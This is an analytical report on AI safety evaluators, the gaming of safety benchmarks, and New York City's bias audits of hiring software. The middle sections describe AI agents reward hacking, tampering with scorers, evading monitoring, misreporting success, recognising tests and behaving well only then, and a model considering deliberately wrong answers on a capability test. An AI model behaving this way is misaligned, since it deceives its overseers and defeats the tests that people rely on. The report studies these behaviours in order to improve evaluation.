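Leicht also wants to separate evaluators from policy advocacy. The same donors often fund evaluators and the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can say the lobbyists are winning business for evaluators with the same funders. Dan Hendrycks, for example, helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it. Leicht would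 make evaluators more strictly commercial and less attached to a cause, and have government institutes and civil society groups commission their work.

This would answer the accusation of self-interest, but developers could refuse a commercial firm access to an unreleased model as easily as they could a nonprofit. If governments lacked the budget and developers became the main customers, evaluators would also exchange one dependence for another. And METR would have to give up a good deal. It advises the European AI Office, and its president testified to the US Senate about AI agents in September 2026, so senators would lose a witness with direct knowledge of the incidents.

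### What evaluators have changed

Defenders reply that regulation needs evaluators first, because legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to run, and it is easier to make an existing practice compulsory than to invent one in a statute. They also say that evaluators helped bring about laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The claim has some support. In September 2023, METR set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. By February 2025, METR could list such policies from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish similar frameworks, so an idea that an evaluator helped develop has become part of the law, although legislators might have acted without it. These laws mostly require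 companies to disclose their plans and report incidents. They don't make a release depend on an outside evaluator's result, so the critics' main objection stands.

There is more evidence that outside evaluations affect safeguards. METR staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in the fall of 2026 METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but it is harder for outsiders to establish how much the companies repaired. METR also published its recommendations on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, together with OpenAI's follow-up. The British institute has a longer record of finding flaws for companies to fix.

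Effects on releases are much rarer. In the clearest case, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. This was the kind of plain recommendation that Leicht asked for, and Anthropic published it in its own system card. Anthropic then released a later version, which it said behaved better. The company was still developing the model and might have fixed the problem anyway, so the case does not prove that Apollo changed the outcome.

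None of this amounts to goal displacement at METR. An organization that had come to value testing for its own sake would defend its tests. METR instead argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. It has since put more work into monitoring systems, companies' risk reports and incidents. This work is closer to METR's purpose, but it makes METR more dependent on the companies because it requires internal records that they can refuse to share.

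## When safety tests become targets

A safety score can rise while the danger stays the same, even when the evaluator takes its purpose as seriously as METR does. Some of the rise may come from luck or a flaw in the test, and some from developers, or the models themselves, learning what the test rewards. Statisticians have a simple formula for the part due to luck, but it does not account for developers or models learning what the test rewards.

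### What a high score is worth

Suppose that every model has some true level of safety and that a test adds an error to it:

score = true safety + error

The error is everything in the score that has nothing to do with safety, such as lucky answers or a scoring program that misreads replies. Suppose also that safety and error are independent, that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both are centered on zero, so an average model scores zero. The expected true safety of a model with score s is then

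s × var(safety) / (var(safety) + var(error))

where var stands for variance, a measure of how widely values spread. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in safety.

If both variances are 1, a model that scores 2 has an expected safety of 2 × 1/2 = 1, so half of its lead over the average model is probably error. If the error variance is 3, its expected safety is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The chance that the model is less safe than average is about 8% in the first case and 28% in the second.

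The top model in a ranking will probably score lower on a second test. A higher score is still a better sign than a lower one, and evaluators can reduce random error by adding questions and repeating runs.

### Effort aimed at the test

The formula assumes that error is random, but a developer can add to it on purpose. For example, a month of safety work might raise a model's safety and its score by 1 each, while a month of practice on similar questions might raise its score by 3 and leave its safety unchanged. A developer whose customers look only at scores will choose the practice, much as Blau's interviewers chose short interviews. With equal variances, the formula gives a model that scores 2 an expected safety of 1. After the practice, the model scores 5 and the formula gives 2.5, although its safety has not changed.

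If the developers of the least safe models practice hardest for a test, the error in its scores is no longer independent of safety. With enough practice, a higher score becomes a sign of lower safety.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example from another industry. The company's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the results were a poor guide to the same car's emissions on the road.

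### Safety scores that tracked capability

A developer can also improve some safety scores just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this was. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them.) They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. For comparison, the correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%.

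| Safety benchmark | What it was meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
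| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. Others had strong negative correlations with capability, meaning that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help a weapon maker. A company could therefore report better truthfulness scores for a model that was more dangerous in the wrong hands.

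Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Small choices in how it was scored made a large difference to how closely it tracked accuracy. In chat models, one common formula, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1%.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods, but the correlation means that the developer would have got the improvement anyway. A weakness of the method is that newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so the two kinds of score can rise together even if neither causes the other.

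The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, but later work has found related problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind for presenting a similar BBQ score as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported when they released a model.

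*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether they are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models in the study. This is possible because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe one. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but was the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge.

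As Wang and colleagues point out, these benchmarks test different behavior, so nobody should expect their results to agree. It is a mistake to use any one of them as a model's "safety score".

### The measurement trap

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco offer a more general explanation in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They argue that AI measurements are part of the system they measure. Developers, evaluators and models in that system are all under the same competitive pressure, and test results feed back into the next round of development.

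In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, described the underlying problem. People who know how they will be assessed start working on the measure instead of its purpose. In a school or a sales office, somebody has to think of a way around the measure, but AI training can produce one without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Test questions can also leak into training data. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened by accident with several standard benchmarks and GPT-4, which made it hard to tell how much of the model's score came from ability and how much from familiarity with the questions.

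Gasser and colleagues overstate the argument when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on. In an ordinary evaluation, the model's parameters stay fixed. The feedback usually comes later, when developers train on similar tasks or use scores to choose between versions. Gasser and colleagues also treat the decay of every measure as inevitable without estimating how fast it happens. The speed matters a great deal to evaluators, who can slow the decay by limiting what developers learn about a test and how often their models can take it.

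### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may pass even if the test questions are sound. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be trustworthy or inclined to plant security flaws. The company developing it runs 1,000 tests and releases it only if it finds no planted flaw.

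If an untrustworthy assistant planted flaws in a random 1% of tasks, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be almost conclusive evidence that an assistant is trustworthy. But if an untrustworthy assistant can recognize tests and behaves well whenever it sees one, it will always pass. If the odds that an assistant is trustworthy were 50:50 before the tests, they would still be 50:50 afterward, however many tests of this kind were run.

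There is evidence that real models have some of this ability. In a 2025 example, a Claude model noted that it was taking a test and that a high biology score would prevent its release. It considered giving wrong answers, then gave the right ones. At the time, Kovařík and colleagues judged models' awareness of their circumstances "not particularly impressive". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. That autumn, Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the British institute's tests, and one of the two proposed explanations was that they were aware of being tested.

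Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior as a result. How often this changes a published safety score is much less clear, because an evaluator who sees only good behavior can't easily tell whether the model is behaving well because of the test.

### What evaluators choose to measure

Evaluators have few staff and need to show results to funders or clients. An automated benchmark quickly produces a score for each new model, and the scores are easy to chart. A long study of whether people could lose control of a system may be inconclusive. An evaluator that wants to stay visible will be drawn to quick tests with comparable results that are easy to publish.

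Clients also help turn safety tests into targets. Gray Swan's page selling private evaluations, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a new model. A law can have a similar effect if it requires one particular number, as New York City's law on hiring software does.

Even researchers who study benchmarks are limited to tests that exist and are practical to run. Desai and colleagues left out tests that needed human scoring, so that they could automate it, and tests that used multi-turn conversations, to limit computing. Ren and colleagues left out hidden behavior planted in a model, among other subjects, because it had no well-established benchmarks. A March 2026 US government report, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that testing before release gets far more resources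 and attention than monitoring afterwards.

Ordinary scores miss some risks, such as the influence AI agents have on one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would have given most of these agents a good score.

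Evaluators can sensibly choose cheap tests to save money as long as they remember what the tests leave out, but they are engaging in metric fixation if they treat the score as if it were safety.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The for-profit evaluation company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on December 1, 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring system without properly doing the task. The published figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

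*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating on the test includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

The 20 models differed widely in how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with openly available weights. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

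The order at the top is uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model had 125 runs, and a single run accounts for 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A developer could lower its figure without making its agents more honest. It could train a model heavily on situations like the test's 11 environments, so that it behaves well only there. Training that punishes only the cheating a monitor detects could produce a model that hides its cheating better. A model might also learn to be careful whenever a task looks like a test. There is no public evidence that any developer has done these things to improve its place in the tracker.

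A developer could also benefit from luck. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model 125 times each, and every version has a true cheating rate of 4%. The chance that at least one version cheats in two runs or fewer, a rate of at most 1.6%, is about 72%. If the developer released that version and quoted this result, the model would look much better than it was. Gray Swan would probably measure a rate of about 4% in fresh runs, which is a good reason to prefer an outsider's test to a number the developer selected.

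The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. On a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that the cheating test should be taken seriously because cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. But a model that behaves well on minor tasks may still misbehave when it has more to gain.

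Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells evaluations to developers. The tracker is too new to show whether Gray Swan will replace a test that stops working, or keep it because the charts are popular.

### The case for keeping score

Without common tests, outsiders would rely mostly on what developers choose to report about their models. A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% gives buyers a reason to ask questions and the worst-performing developer a reason to fix something. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to defeat each one's safeguards reliably. That cost is a better measure of danger than a count of refusals because it affects how many people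 could afford an attack.

Tests also reveal behavior that nobody was looking for. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online. Britain's AI Security Institute warned, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, since more capable models might find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases.

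Exposing a bad measure also requires measurement. Ren and colleagues calculated correlations between scores to show that safety scores were tracking capability. An evaluator that replaced numbers with expert opinion would still face pressure from developers, and outsiders would find its mistakes harder to detect.

### Secret tests, changing tests and real incidents

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Secrecy helps prevent memorized answers, but it does not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and it keeps outsiders from checking whether the items are any good. An evaluator could reduce the second problem by letting another body inspect the items in confidence.

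Changing a safety test makes practising for it less useful. Gray Swan changes its tests through public competitions, 19 so far, in which people invent new attacks on anonymous models. This makes results from different months harder to compare, because the attacks differ as well as the models. Keeping some test items and replacing the rest would keep the results partly comparable.

Random checks are another option. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyzes them with an economic model. Even rare checks can deter an agent from cheating if it can't learn in advance which cases the overseer will examine and the evidence survives its attempts at concealment. If the agent can erase the evidence, the overseer has to deter it another way, for example by giving it credit for stopping so that it gains less by cheating.

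Telling models to be honest does not reliably stop them from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so an evaluator who didn't check for cheating would have overrated their abilities. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form.

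Gasser and colleagues propose using several measures that constrain one another, and having every major evaluation expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. The expiry date makes evaluators justify an old test that they would otherwise keep using out of habit. Someone other than the test's owner should do this check, since an evaluator known for a popular benchmark has an interest in renewing it.

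The best way to check a safety test is to see whether its scores predict behaviour in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. An evaluator could compare such rates with test scores for each model and drop the tests that don't predict them. To distinguish reliably between a model that misbehaves in 2% of sessions and one that does so in 1%, the evaluator would need about 2,300 sessions with each. Developers have far more than that, but outsiders usually don't.

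Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labeled 6% of them as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness, so a test for cheating alone would miss much of what users complain about. The reports are hard to interpret, though, because the collection does not show how many sessions went well, and a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one.

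Collections of incidents also miss whatever nobody noticed. No agent in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, perhaps because no agent has done so or because such cases are the hardest to find. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own capability evaluations, so those eighteen are not an independent check on METR's tests. There are no incidents to compare with for a catastrophe that has never happened. An evaluator can then test only the steps that would lead to it, such as whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor, and has to judge for itself how much it can infer from those steps about the catastrophe as a whole.

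## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers, under Local Law 144, to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it offers an unusually long record of what compulsory AI audits produce. Few employers have published audits, many of the published audits reveal little about whether hiring is fair, and the responsible city agency barely enforced the law in its first two years. Most of these failures result from how the city wrote the law and its rules.

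### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which New York City (2021) defines as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Screening applicants counts as a hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

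The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition. Under NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the law applies only if the employer uses the score to overrule the interview. With the weights reversed, the law applies either way.

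Employers and employment agencies must make sure an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Software vendors have no such duty, because many are outside the city's jurisdiction, but they may arrange audits for their customers to use. According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays them.

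The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit, including the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. It does not have to offer them a human review instead, unless another law requires one.

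The New York City Council set the penalty at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of violations could therefore cost about $547,500. The law does not specify whether the fine applies per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the total could be higher.

### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

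impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the software advances 48 women (24%) and 60 men (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination that needs investigation. The ratio here is exactly at the threshold, and if the software had advanced one fewer woman, it would be 0.78.

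Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. Auditors of these tools replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large difference between groups, because employers often set a higher cutoff. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 5 women and 15 men, the interview rates are 5% and 15%, a ratio of 0.33.

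Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the DCWP's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a ...". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still break federal, state or city discrimination law, but the DCWP does not enforce those laws. It refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

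The law relies on publicity. Its supporters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid unfair employers, and they expected employers to buy fairer software to protect their reputations.

### A search of 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices on employers' websites, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices from 391 employers, including two audits that employers supplied when contacted. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

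These numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law on a large scale. If the students found no audit or notice from an employer, it may not use such software, or may not give it enough weight for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email or posted its audit where the students didn't look. Or it may be breaking the law, through ignorance or on purpose. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer's staff give to a score, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

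Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers giving up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unknown whether their hiring became fairer, because the law does not require an audit of human recruiters.

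The sample consisted mostly of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it says less about warehouses or restaurants.

### How undefined terms were settled

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people working with the law in the second half of 2023. They found that the law's main terms were so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers worked out the meanings among themselves. The auditors often had to negotiate how the new definitions fitted with established employment law. They disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

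Groves and colleagues also attribute the narrow definition of a covered tool to industry lobbying, and report that most companies considered their own tools exempt. The definition covers only software that works out its own weights, so it excludes a tool whose discriminatory weights a person set by hand. Some of the researchers had sent the city comments on the draft rules, so they were not neutral in that dispute. But the city's own text shows that whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses a score.

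Several audit firms told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because a published ratio below 0.80 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost the client far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

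### What the published audits contained

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. People in the audit industry had told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold, so employers may have been withholding bad results.

A later, larger collection had less favorable results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. The difference from the earlier result is smaller than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio puts it in the 53%. Employers were evidently willing to publish some unfavorable numbers, though they may have withheld the worst.

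Gerchick and colleagues found audit reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the DCWP allows when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The agency sets no standards for such data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither could measure how the software treated real applicants.

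Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but an auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers posted reports on software from HireVue, a video-interview company, that appeared to share some underlying results. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If one employer sets a much higher cutoff than the others, the combined figures may hide the effect on its applicants.

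In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not give the information, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 48/300, or 16%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If the tool instead selected all 100 women, women would become the most selected group, with a rate of 148/300, or about 49%, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.61.

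Under the most unfavorable of these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.80. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that an audit with a lot of missing data shouldn't reassure anyone. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked this information for most applicants.

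Many audits also contained clear mistakes or omissions. The city's rule requires auditors to divide by the highest selection rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tools.

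### The Comptroller's findings

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

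The agency took all 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked only companies that had made some visible effort to comply, and could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

For those employers, the agency relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The agency received very few real complaints and had not investigated why.

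Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. The DCWP asks complainants in its guidance to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. A rejected applicant would usually learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that never sends one is less likely to face a complaint.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. The first claim deserves little weight, because the agency had looked for violations mainly where they were least likely and its complaint line mostly didn't work.

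### What the city has changed since

The DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, help from the technology office, and the use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but they report both the promises and the refusals.

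Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office disagreed, and the agency cited a lack of resources.

The DCWP has since gained money, staff and a research division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

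There is little public evidence so far that employers covered by Local Law 144 face stricter checks. More enforcement staff could detect missing audits, but they could not make an employer act on a low impact ratio.

### Disobedience, empty compliance or bad drafting?

Nobody knows how many covered tools are in use, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure comes from employers breaking the law. It is easier to identify which of the known problems the law forbids.

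| Problem | Does Local Law 144 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Using a covered tool without a published audit | Yes |
| Leaving out the date the employer began using the tool | Yes |
| Giving a score slightly less weight so that no audit is needed | No |
| Auditing with invented applicants | No, if there are too few real ones |
| Combining several employers' data | No, if the employer contributed data or is a first-time user |
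| Missing race or sex data for many applicants | No, if the summary gives the number |
| Keeping a tool with a low impact ratio | No |

The first two problems are policy–practice decoupling, since employers are not following the rule. The clearest evidence of deliberate violations is that some clients paid for audits and did not post them, though this comes from anonymous interviews. Most of the other problems are means–ends decoupling, in which an employer can do everything the law requires and learn almost nothing about whether its hiring is fair.

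Bad drafting explains more of the outcome of Local Law 144 than goal displacement does. The city council and the DCWP chose to set no minimum impact ratio, to let employers judge whether the law covered them, and to collect no audits centrally, so these gaps existed from the first day of enforcement. An organization can drift from its purpose only if it first pursued that purpose by suitable means, and the law never provided those means.

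It is harder to judge whether the DCWP's own conduct shows goal displacement. It reviewed 32 audits without checking them properly, and later declined the research most likely to show whether the law was working. An agency that had come to treat handling complaints as its goal might do this, but so might one with too few staff and no statisticians. The DCWP also agreed to fix much of its process after the Comptroller exposed the faults. If it still waits for complaints now that it has more money, a lack of resources will be a much weaker explanation.

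Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and requiring employers to send their audits to a common public collection. Gerchick and colleagues propose making employers register an audit before using a tool, and having auditors calculate how far missing data could change the results.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give audits a consequence, but it would also give employers a reason to choose the time period, data or cutoff that produced a passing number. Under the present definition, an employer with a failing tool could avoid the minimum by claiming to give the score less weight, so the city would have to change the definition before setting a minimum.

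## Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Companies in two other markets choose and pay their own auditors, as employers do under New York's hiring law. In the European Union, the largest online platforms must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Most of these auditors have avoided judging the law's vaguest duties, which are among its most important. Software companies buy a private report on their security controls, called a SOC 2 report, because their customers ask for one. Accountants warn that competition on price and speed is weakening the checks behind these reports. In March 2026 an anonymous critic alleged that one company, Delve, had produced hundreds of SOC 2 reports with the auditor's conclusions already written. Delve denies this.

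### What platform auditors have to judge

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large to contract an independent auditor at least once a year. Holznagel describes the procedure in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The company picks the auditor, pays the fee, and provides access to all relevant data. The auditor assesses whether the company complies with each of its duties under the law, and must recommend specific measures if an opinion is less than positive. The company then publishes the report, along with an account of what it has done about the recommendations.

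Some duties are easy to check. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, and an auditor can ask to see them. Article 35 and the rest of Article 34 are much harder to check. They require platforms to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, and nobody has settled what an adequate assessment looks like.

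The first 19 audits came out at the end of 2024. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, produced 17 of them. For the systemic risk duties, the auditors mostly checked whether a company had a written procedure, whether it had linked each risk to a remedy, and whether its paperwork met the law's formal requirements. Most of their opinions were positive, some with comments. This resembles the pattern Power described in British auditing.

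### Five shortcomings

Holznagel read most of the first audit reports and found five shortcomings. Auditors did not assess compliance with duties that the Commission was investigating, did not define what the law required, did little testing, checked mainly whether risk assessments followed procedure, and declined to judge algorithms.

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six in its audit of TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might have contrary evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. Confidentiality would justify redacting the published report but not skipping the work, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could also have given an opinion and stated what evidence it rested on.

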